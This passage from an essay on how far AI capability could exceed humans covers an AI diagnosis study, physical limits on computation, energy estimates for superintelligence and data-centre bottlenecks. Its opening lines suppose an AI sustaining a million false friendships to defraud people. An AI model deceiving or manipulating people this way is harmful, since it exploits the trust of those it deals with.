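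A limit on how persuasive one conversation can be does not determine how much influence AI could have. Much fraud depends on patience, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat limited patience as a minor human weakness. A swindler can keep up only a limited number of false friendships at once. A machine no more persuasive than the swindler would do far more harm if it could maintain a million of them for months.

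### Diagnosis

The evidence against a limit near the human level is clearer in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2026, reports the results of a study in the journal *Science*. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis.

The study used 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the patient and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and releases only the information requested. This is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the diagnostician has to work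 out which facts matter.

MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the cases. The physicians were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to *Better than a Doctor*, a Korean news report (Park, 2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The AI's estimated testing costs were also a third to a half of the physicians'.

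If a system gets 83% of cases right, the irreducible error on those cases is at most 17%, so physicians who get 64% wrong are far from the limit. Chance and missing data can't explain the difference, because the physicians and the system could request the same facts. The AI's success seems to come mostly from better underlying models, according to Ifeng's *Microsoft Launches AI Medical Diagnosis System* (2026), a Chinese report, which adds that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best and that the panel arrangement improved results further.

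The comparison is still unfair to medicine as a whole. The physicians were generalists working alone. According to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), the study did not include specialists working together on difficult cases, though a generalist in a real hospital would refer such patients to them. The correct answers also came from doctors, so the test cannot show that AI outperforms the profession, only that it outperforms one doctor. And the journal chooses puzzling cases that somebody eventually solved. Many real patients have vague symptoms that no test ever explains, so the irreducible error may be higher in an ordinary clinic.

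The simulation did not show whether patients would recover better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A real patient may forget a symptom or refuse a test, and some diagnoses do not change the treatment. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

The result makes it harder to believe that few tasks leave much room above human performance, though it doesn't contradict either of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, since they never claimed that doctors were near the limit at diagnosis. Generalists miss hard diagnoses mainly because there are thousands of rare diseases and nobody can remember them all. The same difficulty arises wherever the relevant knowledge is written down but is too extensive for one person to remember, as in tax law, drug interactions or the maintenance of old software. A machine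 could be far better than any individual at such work without discovering anything new. Forecasting an election is different because much of the information needed to predict the result isn't written down anywhere.

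## Physical limits on computation and the room left below them

Speed and memory help machines beat people at chess and diagnosis, but both take energy, matter and time, and physics limits what a computer can get out of each. Genewein and colleagues name four such limits on a superintelligence: the Landauer limit on energy, Bremermann's limit on speed, the Bekenstein bound on memory, and the speed of light. Signals in today's computers already travel at a good fraction of the speed of light, but the computers are many orders of magnitude from the other three limits.

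### The heat from erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, liked to say that "information is physical", as *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* recalls. In 1961 he argued that erasing one bit in surroundings at temperature *T* must release heat of at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

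*Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the MIT researcher Seth Lloyd, explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws that govern particles never turn two different states into the same state, but resetting a bit to 0 seems to do that, since the bit may have held a 0 or a 1. The information about its earlier value must therefore move into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Cooling the computer doesn't save energy on Earth. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out into a warm room.

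### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must use at least this minimum energy. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, because anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it loses information when it outputs 0, which could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

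A computer can avoid the loss by keeping the inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores the original bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps like this. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. In principle, such a computer could use as little energy as its designers liked.

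In practice, a reversible computer would still give off some heat, which approaches zero only as the steps become very slow. Errors also occur, and Lloyd notes that removing each erroneous bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, add that preparing blank memory takes energy too. A system with a finite memory that never stops learning will eventually have to overwrite something. Reversible computing could therefore use far less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, but a learning machine would still need some energy to erase information.

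### Speed, memory and distance

The biophysicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed that a computer of mass *m* can process at most

$$\frac{mc^2}{h}$$

bits per second, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. In quantum mechanics, a system needs more energy to change more quickly from one distinguishable state to another, and a kilogram of matter contains only *mc*² of energy.

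*Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls Bremermann's reasoning "almost heuristic", and Lloyd reports criticism that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later gave the idea a more rigorous basis. Their theorem gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a kilogram, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among more components doesn't raise the total, because each component then has less energy and runs more slowly. Reversible computing doesn't raise it either, because the limit depends on the energy a computer contains rather than the energy it turns into heat.

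A computer at this limit would have to convert all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off more than a hundred times the power the Earth receives from the Sun. A designer would therefore be stopped by heat long before reaching Bremermann's limit.

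The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Storing more bits in the same space requires more distinguishable states, which takes more energy, and a region with too much energy collapses into a black hole. Black holes reach the bound exactly. Lloyd's own estimate for a kilogram in a litre is much lower, at about 2 × 10³¹ bits, but a terabyte drive holds only about 10¹³.

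The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. A signal needs at least 2*R*/*c* seconds to cross a computer of radius *R*. For a computer the size of the Earth, that is 42 milliseconds, during which an ordinary processor performs more than a hundred million steps. Such a machine could work on many things at once, but it would be very slow at a calculation in which every step needed a result from the far side.

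This matters less for thinking than it might seem. Nerve signals are slow, taking roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds to cross a human brain, so an Earth-sized computer could be nearly as well coordinated as a brain.

### Forethought's estimate of the headroom

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses limits like these to estimate how much effective compute could grow. Forethought, a research nonprofit, calls it a rough note and deliberately ignores regulation and other human constraints.

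| Source of growth | Reasoning | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training could become far more efficient than human learning | About 12 |
| Chip design | From 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | About 6 |
| Chip production on Earth | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold and the energy supply 3,000-fold | About 5 |
| Solar power in space | Collectors capture the Sun's whole output, a billion times more energy | About 9 more |

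Better software alone would give 12 orders of magnitude, and better software and chip design together would give 18. The total rises to 23 with energy captured on Earth and to 32 with all the Sun's energy.

The figure for chip design comes from Landauer's limit. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, which is enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is three million times the 10¹³ operations per joule that Forethought gives for chips in March 2025, or 6.5 orders of magnitude more. Only about two of those orders of magnitude seem possible with the current type of chip.

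The starting figure was on the high side, because the best chips of early 2025 came close to 10¹³ only with 4-bit numbers. According to Nvidia's published specifications, its 2026 Rubin chips reach roughly 2 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers and half that or less with 8-bit numbers. The current figure for 8-bit work is therefore about 10¹³, and the headroom is still about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The assumption of 10 erasures per operation is more doubtful. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has hundreds of logic gates, most of which lose information. If each operation erased 300 bits, the limit would fall to 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, leaving five orders of magnitude of room. Getting down to 10 erasures would require some reversible computing inside the multiplier, and a fully reversible machine could erase even fewer bits.

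The energy figures come from simple arithmetic about sunlight and leave out the difficulty of building the power plants and chips. The nine orders of magnitude gained by collecting sunlight in space would also come with long signal delays. If the collectors and their computers surrounded the Sun at the Earth's distance, a signal would take more than 16 minutes to cross from one side to the other. The extra energy would run an enormous number of separate minds, but it would not make any one of them think faster.

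### The software figure

Software makes up more than half of the 23 orders of magnitude, and it is the part that physics constrains least. Forethought starts by assuming that a lifetime of human learning requires 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years. It assumes that training GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would require 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of the model's operations is about as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

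Both numbers are uncertain. Other estimates of the brain's speed are a hundred times lower or higher. The figure for GPT-6 assumes that training compute grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so four years of growth at that rate would give only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

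The comparison is also inexact because the model and the person learn different things. A language model learns chemistry, case law and dozens of human languages, more than any person could learn in a lifetime, so some of the extra computation goes toward extra knowledge. But people learn to drive or to judge the mood of a room from far fewer examples than current models need.

The estimate leaves out evolution, which gives people a head start in learning. The human genome, which carries that head start, would fit in less than a gigabyte, and every child reuses it. If evolution produced an efficient way to learn, engineers might find one too, and they would have to find it only once. The brain shows that such a method exists, but not how hard it would be to discover.

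Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, which gives a total range of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. The estimate for brain improvements comes from earlier work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They argue that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that their learning material could be much better, and that evolution had to build brains within tight biological constraints. Since some people learn much faster than others, the average brain can't be the best possible one. These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't establish how much. Davidson and Houlden reached some of their numbers by asking knowledgeable people to guess, and no law of physics rules out much larger ones.

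If we keep their range of 4 to 10 but allow for the uncertainty about the brain and use the lower figure for GPT-6, the range for software widens to about 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. This calculation still takes 4 and 10 as firm bounds, which they are not.

An improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would let a developer train a model equal to Forethought's GPT-6 with 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one current AI chip could perform in about ten seconds. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on about 170 million tokens, or some 1,300 books. This model could not learn all of GPT-6's knowledge from so little text. It might reason as well as GPT-6 and look up the facts, but nobody has shown that this is possible. An improvement this large is therefore much more plausible for reasoning than for knowledge.

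The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is about five times as many as a current chip, but 600,000 times fewer than Forethought's limit. Even if the brain is a hundred times faster than this estimate, it is still far below that limit. The energy that computation requires is therefore not a reason to think that intelligence stops near the human level.

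### Measuring intelligence per joule

Several researchers have tried to connect intelligence directly to energy. Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures. The first is the number of bits an agent learns about the structure of its environment per joule it uses. The second is the agent's control over outcomes, measured in bits, divided by the energy that control requires. An agent that can reliably steer the world into any of eight distinguishable states has three bits of control. For an agent that reuses its memory, Landauer's limit caps learning at 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature.

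A worked example compares two small language models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model's average error on a test text is 2.98 bits per token, compared with 3.44 for the smaller one. Over a billion tokens, the improvement adds up to about 450 million bits. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion extra joules, so the gain was about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

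The apparent gap of more than 21 orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit means little, because Takahashi and Hayashi chose to add up the improvement over a billion tokens. If they had chosen ten billion, the same model would have scored ten times as high. They stress that such numbers are useful only for comparing systems on the same benchmark.

Other measures have similar problems. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides a model's accuracy by the power it uses, and finds that this ratio rose 5.3-fold for models on local devices between 2023 and 2025. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so on any fixed test most of the long-run gains have to come from using less power. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) measures the goal-directed physical work an agent brings about for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. This favors small signals with large effects, so a switch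 that opens a dam could score higher than a mathematician, depending on how one defines the goal and the agent.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, tries to count only information that helps a system predict or control something it needs. In a simple example, three agents see two bits in each of eight rounds, and only one of the bits shows which action is safe. The first agent stores the useful bit, using 16 erasures. The second memorises every combination, using 24 erasures for no additional benefit. The third stores the irrelevant bit, also using 16 erasures, but learns nothing useful. Their scores, in useful bits per erasure, are 1/16, 1/24 and 0.

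This ranking is sensible as a measure of how efficiently the agents learn, but a fully trained system that has stopped learning would also score 0, however capable it was. Djordjevic therefore measures capability separately, by how often a system succeeds across a range of environments, and energy sets no upper limit on that score.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses limits on power and memory to work out when self-improvement could lead to runaway growth. In its model, capability becomes infinite in a finite time if its growth rate is proportional to capability raised to an exponent greater than 1, though a cap on resources can prevent this. But the paper's standard scale for capability measures how far a system's errors on a set of tests have fallen towards the irreducible minimum. The scale itself therefore sets a finite maximum,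 as Legg and Hutter's score does, even if energy is unlimited.

### From computation to intelligence

A limit on energy would limit intelligence only if each unit of intelligence required some minimum amount of computation. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, makes this assumption explicit. If a system's intelligence *I* is at most α times the number of bits it erases, Landauer's limit implies that

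$$E \ge kT\ln 2\cdot\frac{I}{\alpha}$$

The quantity α measures how much intelligence the system gets from each erasure, and physics doesn't determine it. A better algorithm could raise α, so the same energy would support more intelligence. Reversible computing would break the link between intelligence and erasures altogether. The formula would give a ceiling only if we knew the best possible α, and finding that is the same unsolved problem as finding how much software can still improve.

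The value of extra computation also depends on the task. In chess, even an efficient program needs about six times as much computation to look one turn further ahead. The 23 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate would let a program look only about 15 moves further ahead for each player. But enough computation to simulate a whole cell might let a drug designer make discoveries that weren't possible before.

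More computation can also go toward running more AIs, or running them faster, instead of making each one more capable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might give a developer a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A developer that started with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts would then have 30 million, each ahead of the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one. The extra copies and speed would use up a factor of 4,000, leaving a factor of only 250 for making each AI more capable.

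Nobody knows whether Greenblatt's guess is right, but it covers only 6 of the 23 orders of magnitude. Physics leaves room for machines far beyond any human organisation, even if most of the estimated room in software does not exist. The usable share of that room depends on which algorithms people or machines discover and how quickly the returns to computation diminish.

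## The energy and hardware a superintelligence would need

Even if the laws of physics permit a superintelligence, someone would have to build its hardware and supply its power. The human brain uses 20 watts, while a leading AI chip of 2026 draws about 2,000. Some researchers conclude that a machine more intelligent than humanity would need more power than humanity has.

### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

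Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, call energy a "significant if not insurmountable barrier". They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need as

$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}}\; f\; G\; s$$

*E*<sub>brain</sub> is the power one brain uses, which they put at 12 watts. The factor *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and *s* is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set *G* at 8 billion, the world's population, and *s* at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

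The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, which raises the power to 2.7 gigawatts, and the simulation would have to be about 30,000 times faster to run in real time. Stiefel and Coggan arrive at an *f* of 2.7 × 10¹³ and a total of 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine that had to surpass only one person would still need about 800 times that capacity.

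They don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, but they expect it to require something much closer to biology than a silicon chip is. They also think their value of *f* is too low, because the simulation leaves out much of the chemistry inside cells.

A power of 2.7 gigawatts is about 230 million times 12 watts, not the stated 900 million, so both totals are about four times too high. This error hardly matters when the answer is in the trillions. The brain's own power doesn't affect the answer, because multiplying 12 watts by *f* just gives back the power of the simulation, about 78 terawatts (trillion watts) for one human brain in real time.

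### Whether brain simulation is the right yardstick

The Blue Brain figure measures the energy needed to imitate brain cells, which may be very different from the energy needed to think. Applied in reverse, the same method gives the absurd result that an AI chip is 200 trillion times as efficient as the brain. A person imitating a chip by multiplying numbers by hand, one pair every ten seconds, would use 200 joules of brain energy per multiplication at 20 watts. An AI chip in ordinary use performs about 10¹² operations per joule.

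Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation, and they rule out shortcuts through clever programming. They allow that leaving out the biological detail might cut the power demand by a factor of 1,000. That would solve the problem for a machine that had to surpass one person, although they say it would not. With the arithmetic corrected, the demand falls to about 230 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity.

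Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, had already answered a similar argument in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). The physicist Lawrence Krauss had claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg calculated that this implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second in the brain, more than most estimates. He wrote that people who assume a number of operations and convert it into energy can get "any answer you want". *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) supports his point with a range of 10 watts to 100 billion watts for the power needed to simulate a human brain. Stiefel and Coggan's figure is hundreds of times higher than the top of that range.

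Sandberg gives three reasons why a machine might need much less energy than a simulated brain:

- Much of the detail may be unnecessary. A standard model of the electric currents in a neuron takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, and a simpler model that may reproduce the right behaviour takes 13.
- Hardware designed for one type of calculation can save a further factor of 10 to 100.
- A computer can do directly what a person does in a roundabout way. Sorting a list of a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour, or 72,000 joules of brain energy. A laptop does it in less than a millisecond for under a tenth of a joule.

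Sandberg thinks the brain proves that a system can think on 20 watts, but doesn't show that every system must do as much computing as a brain. Other systems might use far less or far more energy for the same mental task, and he thinks nobody can say which until we understand intelligence. That uncertainty weakens Stiefel and Coggan's argument, but it also means that nobody can promise a superintelligence will use little energy.

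A more common way to compare brains with chips is to count operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and that AI hardware in real use performs 10¹² FLOP per joule. At those rates, matching one brain's speed would take 10 kilowatts. The Blue Brain method requires nearly eight billion times as much power. Its less efficient hardware accounts for a factor of about 180, and simulating the biology accounts for the remaining factor of 42 million. Sharma stresses that equal computing speed would not guarantee an equal mind, so 10 kilowatts is also a rough estimate, but it is based on the type of computation that AI systems do.

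### How many people the machine has to match

People achieve far more together than alone, which is why Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 8 billion, but those 8 billion brains spend much of their energy on moving bodies, sleeping and working out things that other people already know. DeepMind defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts, a much smaller group.

The comparison with chimpanzees also gives a reason to doubt the larger number. Twenty people could plan a journey better than a million chimpanzees, even though the chimpanzees have far more brain tissue in total. If a threefold difference in brain size can help produce such a large difference in ability, a superintelligence may not need to match the combined brainpower of everyone it surpasses.

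The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions, with Stiefel and Coggan's factor of 3 held constant. For scale, the United States can generate about 1.2 terawatts of electricity, and the world uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts.

| Power to match one brain | One person | 30,000 experts | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 terawatts (Blue Brain simulation, arithmetic corrected) | 230 terawatts | 7 million terawatts | 1.9 trillion terawatts |
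| 10 kilowatts (Sharma's central figures) | 30 kilowatts | 900 megawatts | 240 terawatts |
| 20 watts (as efficient as a brain) | 60 watts | 1.8 megawatts | 480 gigawatts |

In the top row, superintelligence is out of the question whatever the size of the group. In the middle row, it depends on the group's size. A machine equal to three times humanity would need twelve times the world's energy supply, but one equal to three times 30,000 experts would need about 900 megawatts, the output of one large power station. Under the DeepMind definition, the machine would also have to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time, which would raise its power use to 9 gigawatts. That is less than a fifth of the average power data centres used in 2025.

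### Energy per task

The equation also treats *f* as fixed by today's chips, but it falls whenever hardware or software improves. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy used per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year. Better chips can't explain the whole drop. Sharma notes that Nvidia's Rubin chip, new in 2026, does not clearly perform more operations per joule than its predecessor, because its power draw roughly doubled. Much of its advantage comes from moving data faster between the chip, its memory and neighbouring chips.

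According to the IEA, if simple AI text answers replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (4 trillion watt-hours) a year. Google alone handles more than five trillion searches a year, so one answer must take less than about 0.8 watt-hours, which is what a brain uses in two and a half minutes. The agency adds that agents, long reasoning and video can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

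A request that took a thousand times more energy would use up to 800 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 40 hours. If an agent did a week's work with that energy, *f* would be about 1. If it needed a thousand times more, *f* would be about 1,000, still more than ten orders of magnitude below Stiefel and Coggan's value. The comparison favors the person because it counts only the brain's energy, but a brain doesn't work without a body, and the whole body uses about 100 watts.

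It also favors the machine by leaving out training. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 gigawatt-hours, enough to power nearly 70,000 human brains from birth to the age of 20. But that energy is spread across every copy of the finished model. A better objection is that *f* is known only for work that AI can already do. Stiefel and Coggan don't accept success in limited domains as evidence of human-level intelligence, and the missing abilities could require more energy.

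Total energy use can rise even as the energy needed per task falls. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50% more, because people found more for AI to do.

### What 114 gigawatts would buy

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Its central projection for 2030 was 950 terawatt-hours, and its November outlook gives roughly 1,000 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Using 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing an average of 114 gigawatts, enough to power about 5.7 billion human brains at 20 watts each.

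This compares only the energy going in, so it doesn't show that data centres will soon do most of the world's thinking. A two-kilowatt kettle uses as much power as 100 brains. Comparing the thinking requires knowing how much useful work each system does per joule, and the estimates differ enormously. By Sharma's figures, 114 gigawatts of AI computing would equal about 11 million brains, with a range of one million to 100 million. By the Blue Brain method, it would equal about a seven-hundredth of one brain, while for sorting numbers it would equal far more brains than have ever existed.

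Only part of the electricity will go to AI. The trade publication Enlit reports that AI-focused data centres should use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, a little under half of the total, and some of that will run cooling and other equipment.

People could supply data centres with much more electricity if they chose to. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects the world to use 33,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, of which data centres would take about 3%. Sharma concludes that how much machine thinking the world gets depends mostly on how people allocate energy. Over the next decade, though, developers can use only as much energy as they can deliver to data centres.

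### What slows construction

In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA lists six bottlenecks for new data centres: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. Advanced packaging joins processors and stacks of memory on a shared base with very fine wiring, so that data can pass quickly between them. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

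Memory speed limits how fast a model can write, because the model has to read its parameters for every token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each. Rubin's memory delivers about 22 terabytes per second, so reading them all takes about 4.5 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most 220 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.02 milliseconds, so the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid this waste by serving many users from each reading, but that doesn't make any one chain of thought faster. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data within and between chips could take up most of the time, so adding processors would bring diminishing returns.

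Connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than building its computers. Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas, but satellite images show that work has begun on only about a fifth of those projects. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply would require 30% to 70% more generating equipment than is needed to meet a data centre's demand, and orders for gas turbines had already risen by 70% in 2025. Funding could also run short. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and data centres now need outside investors, who may change their minds. Residents also oppose new sites in many places.

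By 2027, an AI server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and its cooling system would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. Its power draw can also swing by more than half of the rack's capacity within a second, so operators need batteries to protect the grid.

None of these shortages has to be permanent. Manufacturers can build more turbine and memory factories, and the IEA thinks that as they do, demand after 2030 could exceed its projection. But the shortages limit how fast AI can grow, and the delay could be long. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a case in which human-level AI arrives when the world has only twice the computing capacity it needs, and superintelligence needs 100 times as much as human-level AI. Effective capacity in the model then grows by about 28% a year, so the remaining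 fiftyfold increase would take nearly 16 years. It would take less than two at the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. *Recursive Criticality* presents its numbers as assumptions, but the comparison shows how much the delay depends on whether better software can make up for slow construction.

### Waste heat and the final level

Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that this heat, rather than data or money, will become the main bottleneck for AI within decades. They note that solar and wind power redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. They believe too much extra heat could cause the climate to collapse abruptly, but don't give a threshold.

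A rough calculation shows that the limit is real but distant. Spread over the Earth's surface, 114 gigawatts is about 0.0002 watts per square metre. Adding one watt per square metre, which would eventually warm the planet by roughly 0.8 degrees, would take about 510 terawatts, or 4,500 times as much. If data centres ran entirely on nuclear power and their consumption doubled every five years, they would reach that level around 2090. Greenhouse gases are a much more urgent problem for data centres powered by gas.

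At today's efficiency, 510 terawatts would support about 50 billion of Sharma's brain-equivalents, six times the human population, and more efficient chips would raise that number. Solar power would allow still more, although the panels are often darker than the ground beneath them and so add some heat. The 3,000-fold growth in energy supply that Forethought imagines on Earth would have to come almost entirely from sunlight, because producing the same power in reactors would heat the planet by tens of degrees.

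Computers in orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but they would be hard to cool because, without surrounding air or water, they could only radiate their heat. A surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt of heat would need more than two square kilometres of radiating surface.

Heat also limits how compact a machine can be. A machine that is twice as wide, tall and deep, with its parts packed just as densely, produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to lose it through. Beyond some size, the parts have to be more spread out or run more slowly. Either way, a computation that involves the whole machine takes longer, however much energy is available.

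Sandberg's second essay, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, considers growth beyond the Earth. A civilisation can't expand faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Its growth therefore can't stay exponential forever, but it could continue for a very long time. He adds that nobody knows how much energy an intelligence explosion would use. If it depended mainly on a few clever ideas, it might need very little.

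### Instruments and robots

A superintelligence could do mathematics or write software without leaving the data centre. To develop a drug or a better chip, it would also need laboratories, instruments and either robots or people to run them. Extra laboratories would not shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the last. If each experiment requires a cell culture that takes three weeks to grow, 50 in a row take almost three years. A more intelligent system might need only ten, which would take about seven months. Genewein and colleagues suggest that, if further progress in AI required new concepts tested against the physical world, intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science.

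Robots and factories pose a similar problem, because people have to build the first ones with existing factories. Once robots can make more robots, their numbers could grow quickly, within the limits of materials and energy. Intelligence can also reduce the energy that physical work needs. Zhu and Zhu estimate that finding the best routes for the world's 40,000 large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing, whereas poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. If they are right, the wasted fuel contains thousands of times the energy the calculation would use. But even on the best route, a ship needs weeks to cross an ocean.

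## Whether progress could level off far below the physical limits

Even if physics and the energy supply leave room for machines far more capable than people, progress could stall long before anyone builds one. Airliners fly no faster now than in the 1960s, although physics allows much higher speeds. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but it cost too much to run and had no successor. This is a plateau rather than a ceiling, because a cheaper engine could end it. AI has had plateaus too. Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, after programs fell short of their makers' promises, and recovered both times. Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles that might cause another plateau, but don't claim to know which would halt progress for years and which would only slow it.

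### Effective compute and diminishing returns

DeepMind estimates that effective compute is growing tenfold a year, but that growth depends partly on spending, which can't keep rising 2.5-fold a year for long. After ten more years at that rate, the largest technology companies would be investing more than 30 times the size of today's world economy every year.

If spending stayed level, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the best systems stopped improving, abilities that only a few companies can afford now would become cheap. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think the largest training runs could use another 10,000 times as much computing power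 before reaching limits on electricity and other inputs, while algorithms become 1,000 times more efficient. Over a decade, these gains together would increase effective compute about fivefold a year.

What this growth achieves depends on how ability, *A*, rises with effective compute, *C*. Two simple possibilities are

$$A = a + b\log_{10} C \qquad\text{and}\qquad A = kC$$

If ability grows logarithmically with compute, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability, whereas if it grows linearly, the same increase multiplies ability by ten. For example, if a system scores 100 today and a tenfold increase adds 10 points in the logarithmic case, its score would rise to 110, compared with 1,000 in the linear case.

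| Growth in effective compute per year | Logarithmic case | Proportional case |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 points a year | Score multiplies by 10 |
| Fivefold | 7 points a year | Score multiplies by 5 |
| Twofold | 3 points a year | Score multiplies by 2 |

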